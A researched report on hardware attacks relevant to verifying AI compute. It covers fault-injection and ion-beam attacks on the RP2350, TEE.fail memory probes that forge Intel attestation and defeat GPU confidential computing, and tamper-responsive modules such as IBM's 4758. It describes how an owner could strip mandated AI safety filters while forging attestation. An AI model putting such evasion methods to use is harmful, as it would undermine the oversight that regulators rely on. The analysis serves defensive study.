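### A public contest over a one-dollar chip

Raspberry Pi designed its RP2350 to resist attacks like these. It is a microcontroller, a small computer on one chip, used in products such as displays and sensors. It went on sale in August 2024 and costs about $1.10. It has four glitch detectors and a "redundancy coprocessor", which helps software check its own steps. It keeps keys and security settings in antifuses, one-time-writable memory that manufacturers had long advertised as very hard to read from outside. Two independent security firms tested the chip for months before its release.

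The company then invited everyone else to try. It stored a 128-bit secret in the antifuses, turned on secure boot, locked the chip and loaded signed firmware that blocked access to the secret. It offered $10,000 to the first person to retrieve the secret within a month, according to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, which announced the results. Nobody succeeded, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of 2024. In January 2025 it announced four valid entries and paid the full $20,000 for each. A fifth attack came from Hextree, a security company that Raspberry Pi had hired to evaluate the chip.

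The organisers and winners published their methods together. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Security through Transparency*, describe all five attacks.

| Method | What went wrong in the chip | Why the glitch detectors missed it | Fixed in the next revision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage drop on the antifuse memory's supply | The chip misread its security settings and started with debugging allowed | They didn't monitor this supply | Yes |
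| Voltage glitch on the main supply | A skipped instruction made the chip restart into unsigned code | The chip was running at a slower clock speed than they were tuned for | Yes |
| Laser pulse | The chip hashed an approved program in place of the one it was about to run | The light affected only a small spot | Yes |
| Electromagnetic pulses | Two faults left a protected memory page unlocked | The pulses affected only a small area | Yes |
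| Ion-beam imaging | The images revealed stored bits | They can't detect imaging | No |

The first attack, by Aedan Cullen, exploited a safeguard against power failures. A power failure might corrupt the settings as the chip read them, so the chip also read a known test value just before or after. If the test value came back wrong, the chip would treat the settings as corrupt. But when the power dropped, the memory could keep returning the last value it had read correctly, which might be the test value itself. The test then passed, and the chip used the test value as its settings. That value happened to allow debugging and switch on a second pair of processor cores, for which the chip has no secure boot.

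Marius Muench exploited a weakness in the code that handles restart commands. The designers had protected the routine that receives the command against faults, but they wrote the next routine on the assumption that its input was already safe. Because of how the compiler arranged that routine's instructions, skipping either of two instructions led to the most dangerous kind of restart. Muench worked on the attack for several months, with many failed attempts.

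Kévin Courdesses built his own laser equipment on a limited budget and used it to cause a fault after the chip had loaded the program but before it computed the hash. The signature check still worked correctly, but the chip verified an approved program and then ran a different one.

### Sensors and wire mesh

A glitch detector in the RP2350 is a pair of memory cells that should always hold the same value. If a disturbance flips only one of them, the mismatch triggers an alarm that resets the chip. If it flips both, a delay built into one cell makes them disagree at the next clock tick, which also triggers the alarm.

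IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* (2025) measured how well this works. IOActive, a security company and one of the four winners, fired voltage glitches at a chip running a simple test program and counted those that changed the program's result without triggering an alarm. The detectors have four sensitivity settings. At the lowest, they caught nothing and up to 14% of glitches succeeded, and the next setting was no better. At the third, almost 7% succeeded. At the highest, about one in 625,000 did. IOActive could make 30 attempts a second, so a successful glitch at the highest setting took less than six hours on average.

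Those tests ran under ideal conditions, with a program that repeated the vulnerable step every few clock cycles. IOActive thinks a real attack of this kind might take months. Cullen and Muench avoided the problem by attacking where or when the detectors worked badly.

Raspberry Pi also ships the RP2350 with its detectors off, so whoever builds a product with the chip has to turn them on. *Glitch detector*, a data sheet page from the chipmaker Nordic Semiconductor, describes detectors that are active from reset and tuned to trigger before the surrounding logic fails. The tuning matters because a detector that reacts only at the voltage where the circuits it protects fail may trigger too late.

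Other sensors detect other kinds of fault. A clock sensor raises an alarm when the clock runs too fast or too slowly, and some chips generate their own clock so that an attacker can't supply a false one. A temperature sensor stops the chip when it is outside its rated temperature range. A light sensor reacts when somebody opens the package in a lit room, although a laser focused on a spot a few micrometres wide can miss the sensor.

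An active mesh protects against probes and cutting tools. It is a dense pattern of fine wires in the top metal layer of the die, the piece of silicon inside the package. The wires carry signals, and a circuit underneath detects when cutting or bridging a wire changes them. But a mesh on top of the die doesn't protect its underside. Courdesses ground away part of the package and fired his laser through the back of the RP2350, where no wires were in the way.

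In *Black-box Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Memory*, Hériveaux (2020) examined the ATECC508A, a chip that stored the private key in a bitcoin wallet. It had voltage-glitch sensors, a metal shield on top and its own clock generator, but no protection against lasers. In *Defeating a Secure Element with Multiple Laser Fault Injections*, Hériveaux (2021) defeated the chip's successor with two laser faults.

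### Random delays and repeated checks

Software can make faults harder to time by pausing for a random period before each sensitive step. The RP2350's coprocessor can add random delays of up to 127 clock cycles, but Raspberry Pi now advises customers not to use them because they can make an attack easier in practice. Hextree found that an attacker could measure the delays through side channels.

Repeating a check seems more reliable. Boot code can make the same comparison twice, count its steps to detect any that were skipped, and represent "yes" and "no" by values that differ in many bits, so that a single flipped bit can't change one into the other. If each fault succeeds with probability p and the faults are independent, an attacker who needs two in the same attempt succeeds with probability p². On AMD's Zen 3, p was about 1 in 775, so a second check of equal difficulty would have cut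 the probability to about 1 in 600,000. At the same rate of attempts, the average time to a successful attack would have risen from under an hour to more than three weeks.

Real attacks have done better than this formula predicts. Hextree's attack needed two faults in one start-up, and Hextree could produce them with what Raspberry Pi calls "reasonable reliability". An attacker who has tuned the equipment for one fault may find the second much easier, especially if both target similar instructions. After the contest, Raspberry Pi lowered its estimates of how well its glitch detectors work, how hard it is to produce multiple faults and how much a laser attack costs.

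### Missed attacks and false alarms

A more sensitive detector misses fewer attacks but is also more likely to react to ordinary disturbances, such as a poor power supply or a sudden change in the chip's workload. IOActive measured only the missed attacks. For an AI data centre, false alarms could matter just as much. If each accelerator had one false alarm in ten years, an operator with 100,000 accelerators would have about 27 false alarms a day. Resetting the chip each time would be a nuisance and might interrupt a training run, while destroying it each time would lose the operator 10,000 chips a year.

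This explains why chipmakers prefer a reset, but a reset also gives the attacker another try. As a compromise, the chip could count failed starts in fuses and lock itself permanently after, say, 100. At the success rate of the Zen 3 attack, an attacker would then get into about 12% of chips and lose roughly seven for each success. If accelerators cost $30,000 each, the ruined chips would add about $220,000 to the cost of each success, not counting chips lost while finding the right timing. A faulty power supply could also cause 100 failed starts, so the manufacturer would need either a way to distinguish this from an attack or a budget for replacements.

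### Reading antifuses under a microscope

Ion-beam imaging exposes stored secrets without causing a fault. In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) describe IOActive's winning entry. They opened the chip, removed layers until they reached the antifuse memory and scanned it with a focused ion beam. In the image, programmed cells looked different from blank ones. Preparing the chip took a day, and scanning it took a few hours. After practising on blank chips, they needed only one target chip.

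Neighbouring cells share an electrical contact, so the images show only whether at least one of the two cells in each pair holds a 1. This is enough to read a key if the other cell in each pair is blank, which is likely when a short key sits alone on a page of memory. Raspberry Pi recommends storing the opposite of each bit in the other cell of its pair, so that every pair contains exactly one 1 and all the pairs look alike.

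IOActive believes an attacker could separate the paired cells by editing the circuit with the ion beam. To counter this, Raspberry Pi suggests spreading a secret over a larger block of data and recovering it by hashing the whole block, so that the attacker has to read many bits correctly. It also advises giving each device its own key, so that one successful scan doesn't compromise every device. The attack has a moderate chance of destroying the chip before it yields anything.

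Secure boot doesn't rely on a stored secret, so imaging mainly threatens the keys that decrypt firmware and the device identity keys used for attestation. IOActive expects the method to work on antifuse memories in general, but by the end of the contest it had tried it only on the RP2350's, which is made with a 40-nanometre process. AI accelerators are made with much finer processes, and their makers may choose a different kind of fuse.

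### What the next revision fixed

Raspberry Pi released a corrected version, the A4, in July 2025. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* explains that the new boot ROM closes the holes used by Muench, Courdesses and Hextree and adds further defences. New circuitry around the antifuse memory stops Cullen's attack. The memory cells are unchanged, so imaging still works and customers have to store their secrets in a way that protects against it.

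The company made the changes by redrawing some of the metal wiring layers without altering the transistors underneath. This is cheaper than a new design, but a manufacturer can replace a boot ROM this way only in chips it has not yet made. Raspberry Pi withdrew its remaining stock of the old version, but by then it had sold more than half a million of its own boards with the RP2350. Owners of old chips could block two of the attacks by permanently disabling certain features, in one case giving up firmware updates over USB. They had no remedy for Cullen's and Courdesses's attacks. A company that found such a flaw in an accelerator would have to either replace chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars or leave them vulnerable.

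Along with the A4, Raspberry Pi launched a second contest, this time for a side-channel attack on the code that decrypts firmware. Nobody had won after almost six months. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) made the task easier by removing one of the code's main defences, the random order in which it accesses memory.

### A laser attack on the corrected chip

The A4's protection against faults lasted a little over a year. In November 2026, *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (Plin, 2026) reported the recovery of a 128-bit test secret from an A4 with its glitch detectors at maximum sensitivity. Plin did the work as an intern at Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, and told Raspberry Pi about it in July.

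The weakness was in how the A4 controls its debug port. The chip stores the ban on debugging in eight copies, any three of which are enough to enforce it, so corrupting one or two has no effect. But a single software-writable register can override the ban while the chip is running. Plin used a laser to flip two bits in that register, even with the chip's software lock on those bits turned on. The maker describes the lock as protection against accidental changes.

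Transistors give off a faint infrared glow when they switch. To find two bits on the die, Plin photographed the chip through its back while it repeatedly flipped different bits of the register, then subtracted one picture from another to see where the glow changed. Five series of pictures took about 11 hours each. They narrowed the search enough that the successful laser scan covered only 0.006% of the chip's logic area.

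The contest firmware blocks access to the secret at every start, so opening the debug port wasn't enough to read it. But the RP2350 has a rescue mode, meant for recovering a device with broken software, that halts the chip before any firmware runs and therefore before the block is in place. Plin concludes that firmware can't fully prevent the attack, because it doesn't run in time, and that designers should make the register that enforces the setting redundant, as the stored setting already is. The same applies to a usage policy in an accelerator's fuses, where storing eight copies of a rule is of little use if changing one bit elsewhere can disable it.

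Plin's equipment cost about $250,000, roughly 6,000 times as much as the kit used to defeat AMD's processors. Most of that is a one-off cost, F in the earlier inequality. After calibration, the laser could reopen the debug port in as little as five seconds, so the main cost per device is the delicate job of exposing the back of the chip. Plin attacked only one A4, so it is unclear how much of the calibration an attacker would have to repeat on another chip.

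## A thousand-dollar memory probe against attested GPU computing

The laser attack on the RP2350 needed a costly laboratory and an exposed chip. In October 2025, a team mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University broke the protection of much more expensive processors with a probe that cost less than $1,000. They tapped the wires between a server's CPU and its memory, so they didn't have to open a chip. The attack let GPU workloads pass Nvidia's attestation while running without any protection.

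### A probe made from second-hand parts

A server's memory sits on modules that plug into the motherboard, so data leaving the CPU travels over wires that anyone who opens the server can reach. A CPU with a trusted execution environment therefore encrypts the data before sending it. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that the unencrypted addresses on these wires still reveal which parts of memory a protected program is using. But the equipment for this kind of attack reportedly cost around $170,000, and companies that relied on trusted execution environments often argued that only a well-equipped laboratory could attack them.

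Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, say that price is vastly overestimated. They built their interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons, bought the parts on second-hand marketplaces and recorded the signals with outdated logic analysers. The interposer worked on DDR5, the current generation of server memory, in machines with Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. Intel's security announcement, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), adds the fourth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 to the affected processors.

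The probe can read memory traffic but can't change it, and it monitors only one of the 16 or more memory channels in a server of this kind. But the attacker also runs the server's operating system, and confidential computing is supposed to withstand a hostile operator. The team used their control of the operating system to steer the data they wanted onto the monitored channel.

### How repeated ciphertext gives values away

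Intel's memory encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same value written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The ciphertext depends only on the value, the address and a secret key that stays the same between writes.

Suppose that a program keeps a number from 0 to 3 in memory. An observer who has watched it store all four numbers in a known order could have compiled this dictionary (real ciphertexts are much longer):

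| Value | Ciphertext at address 100 | Ciphertext at address 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9C | 41 |
| 1 | 27 | E8 |
| 2 | F0 | 0B |
| 3 | 5A | 96 |

If 27 later appears on its way to address 100, the observer can tell that the number is 1 without knowing the key or breaking the cipher. The dictionary works only for address 100, because the same number encrypts differently at address 200, but the observer can compile another dictionary there.

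This works only for data with few possible values. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to list. But signing software often processes a large secret in small pieces. The signature scheme in this attack draws a new secret number k for each signature. The program cuts k into chunks and uses each chunk to pick an entry from a table it has just calculated. With four-bit chunks, for example, the table has only 16 entries. Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertexts of the entries and matched each one the program picked, which gave them k piece by piece.

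Once k is known, the private key d follows from the public signature. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, where h is the hash of the message and n a public constant:

s = (h + r·d) / k (mod n)

Only d is then unknown, and rearranging gives

d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n)

A single signature is therefore enough.

### The stolen key belonged to the CPU

The team took the provisioning certification key from Intel's servers. This key certifies a CPU's attestation keys, and both of Intel's trusted execution environments depend on it for attestation. TDX protects whole virtual machines, and the older SGX protects single programs. A small Intel program guards the key inside an SGX enclave, a protected region of memory. Normally the key certifies only attestation keys that belong to another Intel program, which signs the reports. With the stolen key, the team certified their own attestation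 key and could sign any report they liked, on any computer.

The attacked machine was fully patched, and Intel's verification system gave it the highest status, "UpToDate". *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses this technology, puts the time to extract a key at about 15 minutes. It also describes a forged report that received the top rating even though its measurements were nonsensical.

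On AMD's Zen 5, the team extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine. The processor's Ciphertext Hiding feature stops the operator's software from reading the virtual machine's encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop a probe from reading the encrypted data on the memory wires. The attack worked even though the software used OpenSSL's constant-time code, which is written so that its running time reveals nothing about the key. These were a customer's keys, not the one AMD's processor uses for attestation, so the forged reports concerned Intel machines.

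The team also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose participating computers all keep the same master key inside SGX. They read one computer's private key directly from its protected memory and used it to obtain the master key. This attack did not touch Intel's attestation programs, so better protection for Intel's certification key would not have stopped it.

### How an unprotected GPU workload passed attestation

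SecurityWeek correctly reported that the stolen keys could compromise Nvidia's confidential computing. The team exploited the GPU's dependence on the CPU, and did not extract a GPU's key or load unsigned firmware onto a GPU.

A customer who rents a confidential GPU receives two reports. The CPU's report identifies the software in the virtual machine, and the GPU's report, backed by the certificate chain described earlier, identifies the GPU's firmware and settings. Intel's documentation for its attestation service describes collecting the two independently. The software in the virtual machine links them. If the CPU's report shows that approved software is running, the customer can rely on that software to request the GPU's report from the GPU that will actually do the work and to encrypt everything it sends there.

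| Evidence | What the customer concludes | What was true in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| CPU report | Approved software is running in a confidential virtual machine | Forged; no protection was on |
| GPU report | A genuine Nvidia GPU is running approved firmware in confidential mode | True of a GPU in a different computer |
| Both together | This virtual machine is using that GPU | False |

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala Network for running ordinary applications inside TDX. They passed Nvidia's attestation with a report from another computer and ran two applications without protection, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model. Anyone who trusted the attestation would have sent their prompts and data to a machine whose operator could read them.

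The GPU's report was genuine, so checking it more strictly wouldn't have exposed the fraud. The customer would need proof of which computer the GPU was plugged into, and today that proof comes from the CPU. This is one form of the relay problem that Nvidia's engineers list as unsolved.

### Nvidia's promise and Intel's small print

Nvidia had promised more than the CPU makers had. It set the goal of stopping probes on DDR memory in Nertney's *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (2023) and restated it two months before TEE.fail. But CPU makers are responsible for encrypting that memory, and Intel had published a paper in 2021 on the limits of its encryption against physical attackers.

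Nertney's paper explains the weakness of deterministic encryption. If the GPU encrypted the same message twice with the same key, the same ciphertext would appear on the PCIe connection, which the paper calls "unacceptable" because an observer could learn from the repetition. To prevent this, Nvidia mixes a value that changes with every message into the encryption, which also stops an attacker from replaying old messages. The customer's data therefore had randomised encryption on its way to the GPU but deterministic encryption in the server's memory. The probe could not reach the GPU's own memory, which is inside the chip's package.

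Intel once had stronger encryption too. The SGX version in its PC processors varied the ciphertext on every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and servers needed up to a terabyte. To vary the ciphertext, the processor has to keep a counter for each small block of memory and check that nobody has set it back. With 64-byte blocks, 512 megabytes need about 8 million counters and a terabyte about 17 billion, and looking them up slows the machine. Intel dropped the counters for servers, which also removed the protection against altered or replayed data.

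Some users still don't account for this change. In their August 2026 benchmark, Asad and Grunseid assume that the hardware detects any replay of old memory contents. The assumption is reasonable for software attacks, but Intel explicitly doesn't promise such detection against someone with a probe.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two attacks on the older DDR4 memory had appeared a month earlier. WireTap, by largely the same team as TEE.fail, used a passive probe and the same kind of dictionary to extract an attestation key from SGX on third-generation Xeons. It cost under $1,000 and took less than 45 minutes, according to the Ritual engineer's review, and the team used a forged report to join Secret's test network and receive its secret seed. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a module that cost less than 50 euros and worked on both Intel and AMD servers,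 according to KU Leuven. Unlike WireTap and TEE.fail, it interferes with the signals. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that it makes several addresses lead to the same physical memory location, so that an attacker can reach protected data through an address that looks harmless. Intel recommends countering this with the integrity mode of its newer Xeons, which can detect moved or altered data but doesn't stop an attacker with a passive probe from noticing repeated ciphertext.

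### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD did not dispute that the attacks work. Intel said TEE.fail doesn't change its earlier statement about the DDR4 attacks, which was that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its memory encryption. It had declined to assign the DDR4 attacks a CVE, the standard catalogue number for a security flaw. It also told the researchers that it can't change the encryption engine in existing processors with an update. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigation because AMD also considers physical attacks out of scope.

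The researchers also notified Nvidia, according to CyberInsider. An attack that requires only a hobbyist's soldering skills hardly counts as one of the "sophisticated" physical attacks that Nvidia excludes. Nvidia's best defence is that the failure occurred in another company's chip.

Whether the exclusion is reasonable depends on who relies on the machine. It mostly is for a company that rents confidential GPUs from a large cloud provider. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres. An intruder would have to get equipment past this security, fit it to a live server and leave with the data, and several people would probably find out. But because the probe needs only 15 minutes, customers depend mainly on the guards and the honesty of the staff, even though confidential computing was sold as a way to avoid trusting the operator.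 KU Leuven names maintenance workers and state surveillance as possible routes in, and guards are unlikely to turn away officials with a court order.

The customer also has to know that the machine is in the guarded building. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) calls this a blind spot, because confidential virtual machines certify what code is running but not where. On Google's cloud, attestation for Intel machines showed a genuine processor and Google's firmware, but Google publishes that firmware, so someone who started it on a server in a basement would get a report that looked the same. Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds add the company's own signature. Without such a signature, an attacker who can redirect the customer's connection could use a stolen key to answer from a machine at home.

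### When the other side owns the building

The guards do not help a regulator check on a foreign government, or on a company that controls its own data centre, because they work for the party under inspection and mainly keep the regulator out. The owner has plenty of time to install the probe, and an inspector may find no trace of it afterwards.

This matters because confidential computing has become a popular idea for AI agreements. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) proposes using it to prove that every request to an AI model passes through required safety filters and audit logs, without anyone reading the users' conversations. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have already built private AI services on similar designs, so a regulator could reuse checks that companies are paying for anyway. But the proof that the filters are running would come from the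 CPU's report, and an owner with a stolen CPU key could remove the filters and sign a report that they are still in place.

Gloria Z thinks the biggest obstacle is that the hardware is hard to audit. An audit would help against hidden back doors, but not against this probe, because Intel had already described the weakness openly and even chips that exactly match their design have it.

In terms of the earlier inequality, the researchers have already paid most of F, and c is small because no chip is at risk. Each CPU's reports include its unique identity, so a regulator with a register of CPUs would notice if the same identity appeared in reports for a thousand servers. To avoid this, the owner would need a key from every server. Suppose a site has 10,000 GPUs, eight to a server, and one key per server is enough. At 15 minutes per server, a single probe would need about 13 days for all 1,250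 servers, plus the time to open them and move the probe. A government has the resources to do this many times over. The register still has some value, because work on 1,250 servers involves more people, any of whom might reveal it.

A rule enforced by the GPU's own firmware would survive this attack. The GPU still refuses unsigned code and its attestation key remains secret, so a regulator could learn which firmware each registered GPU had loaded. But the regulator couldn't rely on any statement about what the rest of the server was doing, including which model it ran or how many people used it.

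### Vouching for the machine

Blockchain networks that let strangers join with only a valid attestation report were the most exposed to TEE.fail. They face a problem similar to the regulator's, because the stranger owns the hardware and may profit from cheating. On BuilderNet, an Ethereum service that processes millions of dollars a month, the team showed that a dishonest operator could read confidential settings and trade ahead of users without being detected. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that every network that published a response either already restricted who could take part or did so afterwards.

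These restrictions amount to having someone vouch for the machine. Intel has published Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data-centre operator signs the identifier of each CPU it controls. A factory reset gives the CPU a new identifier and cancels old endorsements. When the review appeared, the software tools weren't available yet, and AMD had announced nothing comparable. Proof of Cloud, a joint effort that several of the affected networks support, sends people to confirm that a given provider has particular hardware. It also plans cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring, but only the visits were in operation, and visiting every CPU is slow. *TEE Anchor*, published in September 2026, also proposes endorsement by an organisation, on the grounds that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic.

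Endorsement is a sensible fix for a cloud customer, who already trusted Google's guards and now has Google vouching for them with a signature. A regulator can't accept the same signature when the operator is the suspect. Human witnesses would be more useful, provided that both sides accept them and that something stops the owner from fitting a probe after they leave. A camera in the server room could do this, or a sealed enclosure that blocks access to the memory slots.

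New CPUs could bring back encryption that varies with each write, but this would make them somewhat slower. Chuang and colleagues think doing this for a terabyte of memory needs more research, and they expect probes to remain usable for the foreseeable future. They tested Intel and AMD processors, not Nvidia's Vera, so a Vera Rubin rack's exposure depends on how Vera encrypts its memory and how easily someone can reach the wires.

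Blackwell's newer way of connecting to a CPU doesn't solve the problem either. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a standard called TDISP that lets the GPU join the CPU's trusted environment directly, with hardware encryption on the link between them. This removes some copying, but a remote customer still learns about this setup from the CPU's report, which anyone with a stolen key can forge.

In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described a software attack that extracts the seed behind the attestation keys of an AMD Milan server processor without any probe. The attack combines a flaw in how AMD's security processor decrypts firmware with weak access control in the circuit that reads the fuses. Buhren and Krachenfels had obtained the seeds of Milan's generation, Zen 3, five years earlier with a voltage glitch. AMD's exclusion of physical access doesn't cover the new attack, because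 the attacker never has to open the server.

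## Sealed modules that erase their keys: IBM's coprocessors and payment terminals

A memory probe works only if the attacker can reach the wires. Banks had to prevent such access long before AI companies did, because their computers hold keys from which a thief could calculate customers' PINs. Banks keep these keys in hardware security modules, small sealed computers that erase their secrets when somebody breaks in. IBM has published an unusual amount about how it builds its modules. Its 4758 went on sale in 1997, and IBM (2023) describes the current model, the 4770, as part of its z16 mainframes.

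### From a lid switch to a wrapped circuit board

The earliest modules were microprocessors in strong metal boxes. Opening the lid cut the power, and the memory lost its contents. University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, a set of web pages from 2001, explains that attackers could drill through the lid, so manufacturers added light and tilt sensors, and later cast the electronics in epoxy resin. But anyone who looked like a maintenance engineer could scrape the resin away with a knife in a few minutes and probe the processor's wires. IBM therefore wound thin wire around the electronics of an experimental module called µABYSS before adding the resin. A knife or drill would break the wire, causing the module to erase its keys.

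The 4758 has a flexible sheet in place of the wire. *Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1999) describes how the authors and their colleagues at IBM designed it. The sheet contains several layers of fine conductors and is folded around the circuit board like gift wrap. A circuit inside detects breaks, short circuits, changes in conductivity and contact between layers. The conductors are made of a nonmetallic material that closely resembles the sheet and the resin around it, so attackers have trouble finding them or removing the resin without damaging them.

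A standard connector would have needed a hole, so the designers instead led a thin, flat cable out between the folds. A grounded metal shield encloses the whole package and reduces the radiation that a side-channel attacker could measure.

Only a small memory inside the module needs to be erasable. A battery keeps it powered when the module is unplugged. The module can keep larger amounts of data in ordinary flash memory, or even on the host computer's disk, if it encrypts them with a key stored in the small memory. Erasing that key makes all the data unreadable.

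### What happens when a drill cuts a conductor

In the 4758, a drill that reaches the sheet sets off the following sequence.

1. The drill cuts a conductor or connects two that should be separate.
2. The monitoring circuit registers the change. It runs on the same battery as the key memory, so unplugging the module first doesn't disable it.
3. The circuit connects the key memory's power line to ground. It also isolates the memory's other lines, because current arriving through them could keep the memory powered.
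4. The memory loses the keys. The processor doesn't have to overwrite them, so the erasure works even if the attack has already stopped the processor.
5. The module erases its working memory and holds the processor in reset, a state in which it can't run anything.

The lost secrets include the private key the module uses to prove its identity, so an attacker can't rebuild the module and pass it off as genuine.

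A bank mainly needs the module to erase its keys, since the 66-megahertz processor inside has little value to a thief. A usage policy on an AI accelerator, where the processor itself is valuable, would depend much more on the reset that keeps the chip from running. An attacker who had already opened the enclosure could presumably release that reset.

Memory colder than about −20 °C can keep its contents for many minutes after the power is cut, according to the University of Cambridge. An attacker could therefore freeze the module, cut through the enclosure and read the keys even after the alarm has cut the power. To prevent this, the 4758 erases the keys if it gets too cold, while the memory is still warm enough to lose them. Ionising radiation can also make memory retain its contents, so the module has a radiation sensor. Memory that stores the same value for years can acquire a permanent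 trace of it, so the software periodically inverts the stored bits.

| Condition | Response of the 4758 |
|---|---|
| Break, short circuit or changed conductivity in the sheet | Erases the keys |
| Temperature below a set minimum | Erases the keys |
| Temperature above the operating limit | Holds the processor in reset |
| Temperature above the storage limit | Erases the keys |
| Supply voltage too low | Holds the processor in reset; the alarm circuit can switch to the battery |
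| Supply voltage too high | Erases the keys |
| Significant ionising radiation | Erases the keys |
| Irregular external clock | Uses internally generated clocks |

The module only pauses during power cuts or in warm rooms, because both are common. It can't be as tolerant of cold, because an attacker could chill the module to keep its keys from being erased.

### The price of a false alarm

Each module generates its identity key inside the enclosure at the factory, so the module has to stay within its safe temperature range on its way to the customer. A cold warehouse or a badly handled battery change will erase the key. Some newer enclosures need no battery because they derive the key from the cover.

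Smith and Weingart wanted to revive modules that had erased themselves by accident, but concluded that the problem was "basically unsolvable". After the erasure, a module that merely got cold has no secret left to distinguish it from one that an attacker opened, altered and rebuilt. They designed a revival procedure that would permanently mark the module's new certificate as suspect. IBM's support team decided not to offer it, so a customer loses the module after a false alarm. That may be acceptable for a bank with a few dozen modules and backup copies of its keys, but it would be much harder to accept in a data centre with 100,000 accelerators.

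The designers didn't trust tamper evidence as a cheaper alternative. They feared that a skilled attacker could reassemble a module well enough to fool even trained analysts. The person who unpacks the module probably can't examine it forensically and may be the attacker. The manufacturer could examine it but might not want to be liable if it approved an altered module. Petrie and Aarne ask only that tamper evidence reveal tampering with a large number of AI chips, which is easier than detecting one perfectly rebuilt module.

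A sealed module also hides its contents from an honest buyer. Smith and Weingart suggest that a suspicious customer buy several and cut some of them open. If a fraction f of the modules contain something other than what IBM advertises, opening n of them at random finds at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one module in 20 is false, opening 60 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Opening 60 sealed accelerators at $30,000 each would destroy $1.8 million worth of chips.

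### What the four FIPS levels mean

The US government's standard for equipment that handles keys is FIPS 140, now in its third version, FIPS 140-3. According to SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, accredited independent laboratories do the testing, and the American standards institute NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the programme. The standard has four levels. For a physical module, they require roughly the following:

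| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production quality; software alone can also qualify |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of intrusion |
| 3 | A strong case or hard resin, with erasure when someone opens a cover |
| 4 | A sensing envelope around the module that triggers erasure when someone penetrates it |

At Level 3, testers open the covers to see whether the module erases its secrets, and they try to get through the case or resin without seriously damaging what is inside. They also test the module at abnormal voltages and temperatures, unless it has its own sensors for these. Level 4 requires the sensors, and testers attack the envelope itself, for example by cutting, drilling, grinding or dissolving it. The module must erase its keys before the testers can reach them. Level 4 of the new version also requires protection against fault injection.

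Smith, Perez and colleagues report in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* that the 4758 earned the world's first Level 4 certificate in November 1998. Cryptsoft's *Certificate 117*, a copy of an official listing from 2000, lists one variant of the 4758 at Level 3 overall because of its physical security, although its design met Level 4. IBM's later models, from the 4765 to the 4770, also reached Level 4.

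A high security level doesn't cover every kind of attack. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) gives the 4770 Level 4 overall but marks "Mitigation of Other Attacks" as not applicable. In the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, this category included power analysis and timing attacks, so the certificate doesn't show how well the 4770 resists them.

It is unclear whether any product holds a current Level 4 certificate. All FIPS 140-2 certificates, including those of IBM's 4769 and 4770, were due to become historical on 21 September 2026, and American agencies must now buy products certified under FIPS 140-3. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026), a copy of NIST's list of products under test, shows two versions of the 4770 still waiting in late May, one of them after 16 months. Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification* reports that certification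 is in progress for another Utimaco module, designed for Level 4 physical protection. In July, Thales TCT (2026) announced Level 3 for its new American-made modules. The change in certificate status does not weaken the 4770's enclosure, but a buyer who needs a current Level 4 certificate may have to wait.

Nvidia had a module on the same test list, under the name Vera PSC. The list doesn't give the level Nvidia is seeking.

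### Breaking the 4758 without opening it

In November 2001, two Cambridge researchers, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, showed how one dishonest bank employee could extract the secret keys from a 4758. They used commands that the module's banking software, the Common Cryptographic Architecture, accepted as legitimate. They didn't touch the enclosure, and knew of no successful attack on it.

The most valuable target was the key that a bank uses to calculate a customer's PIN from the account number. A thief with this key and a list of account numbers could make cards that worked in cash machines. According to the University of Cambridge, the attack needed one employee with permission to combine parts of a key, about 20 minutes of access to the module, a $995 circuit board and about two days of computation. The researchers later cut the access time to 10 minutes.

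Three design decisions in the software made the attack possible. When banks exchanged a key, they divided it among three employees so that none knew the whole key, but any one of them could alter the resulting key. The software didn't keep the two halves of a long key together, so an attacker could mix halves from different keys. It also set no limit on how many keys a user could create.

The missing limit greatly reduced the cost of guessing. The module used DES, an old cipher with 2⁵⁶ possible keys. The researchers' board tried 33.33 million keys a second and would have needed more than 30 years on average to find a particular one. But Clayton and Bond, in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, searched for 16,384 related keys at once, any of which would do. The average time to find the first was then

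2⁵⁶ / (16,384 × 33.33 million per second) ≈ 132,000 seconds, or about 37 hours

The attack needed two such searches, and the actual runs took between 5 and 37 hours.

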